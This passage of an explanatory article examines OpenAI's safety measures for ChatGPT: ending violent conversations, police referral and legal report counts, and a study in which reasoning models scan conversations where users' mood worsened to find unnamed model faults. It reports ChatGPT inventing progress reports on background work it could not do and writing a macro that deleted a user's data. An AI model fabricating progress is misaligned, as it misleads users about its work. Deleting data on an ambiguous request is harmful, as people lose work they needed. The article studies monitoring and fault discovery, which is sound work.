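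Some responses do less harm than a police visit when unnecessary, so they can have lower thresholds. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account if this happened repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Since July, the company has also notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Ending a chat annoys a crime novelist for a few minutes and doesn't require a reviewer. But it does little to stop a determined attacker, who can open another account, and it may cut off the conversation before the user writes the message that would have convinced a reviewer of the danger.

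### What the referral counts show

OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police at the time of the 2025 meeting, according to the Journal's sources. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

The looser criteria are a likelier cause of the increase than growth in use, as are better detection, more reviewers and greater caution after the lawsuits. Use can't have grown enough to explain it, because people were already sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. The two figures may also measure different things, since one comes from anonymous employees and the other from a company post that gives no breakdown by country, outcome or type of threat.

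At the 2025 volume, even the higher figure amounts to only about one referral for every billion messages. This rate doesn't show whether OpenAI refers too few people or too many. If the referred users had an average 3% chance of attacking someone, about 194 of the 200 would never have done so, but the referrals could still be worthwhile under a 1% threshold.

OpenAI makes far more reports where the law requires them. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with about two police referrals a day in the third quarter. US law requires companies to report child exploitation material they find, so staff don't have to predict what the user will do next. A legal duty to report violent threats, which Marple favours, would be harder to write because somebody would still have to decide which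 threats were credible.

Governments can also initiate contact by requesting user data from OpenAI. The company may release data without a court order if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The request and referral counts measure different parts of the process, so their sum is not the number of dangerous users.

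Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* also reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. A count of referrals to police would be more informative if the report also included the number of cases at each earlier stage, how long they waited, and what the police found. To learn how often reviewers wrongly dismiss flags, OpenAI would also need a second team to review a random sample of the dismissed ones.

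### Searching for unknown faults

Human review depends on staff knowing what to look for. OpenAI's investigators once searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for users in psychological distress, and the company did not see how common disturbing conversations had become, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

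*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to find problems that nobody has named in advance. Reasoning models read past conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and group similar faults.

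The method found a variety of faults. In response to an ambiguous request, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. It promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. It also ended eight consecutive replies with the same unnecessary question, a fault that can't be seen in any single reply.

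Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. How much this helps reviewers find a fault depends on how common the fault is. The table assumes that people review 500 conversations and that a conversation in which the user's mood worsens is twice as likely as an average one to contain the fault.

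| Share of all conversations with the fault | Found in 500 random conversations | Found in 500 worsening conversations | Worsening conversations to read for 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.15% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 6,700 |
| 0.001% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

The signal halves the work of finding examples. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 20, a team can collect 20 examples in a morning or two. But if a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the average wait for a single example is still 100 days, down from 200. By comparison, conversations that the example classifier flags are almost 900 times as likely to be harmful as ordinary traffic.

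The middle row shows that an uncommon problem can still affect many people. Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of users showed clear signs of possible suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. With 900 million users, that is more than a million people a week. The figure is a share of users, not conversations, and it measures distress rather than faults in the model. If reviewers selected conversations using a signal that only doubled the rate, they would still read hundreds for each one that mattered.

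With a twofold difference, most violations still happen in conversations that do not get worse. For example, if 5% of conversations get worse and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they account for less than 10% of all violations.

Sheahan doesn't report how common violations were in either group, or who decided that a conversation contained one. If the same model judged both the user's mood and ChatGPT's conduct, it might have checked that conduct more closely when the user was upset, which would exaggerate the difference. It is somewhat reassuring that the models, without being told what to expect, detected known differences between versions of ChatGPT, such as GPT-5's less casual tone compared with GPT-4o's.

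Newer models also judged the severity of faults more accurately. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, which was more accurate than o1, and GPT-5 had the best balance of precision and recall. OpenAI had deliberately included a higher proportion of faults in the test set than occurs in real traffic, so precision would be lower in deployment.

The signal is probably weakest for deliberate misuse. A scammer who gets a convincing phishing message has no reason to be upset, and the victim isn't in the conversation. Sheahan's team did find a possible romance scam, in which a user wanted help asking someone for a gift card, but only because the user's messages to the other person were full of distress. Sheahan calls it a fortunate catch.
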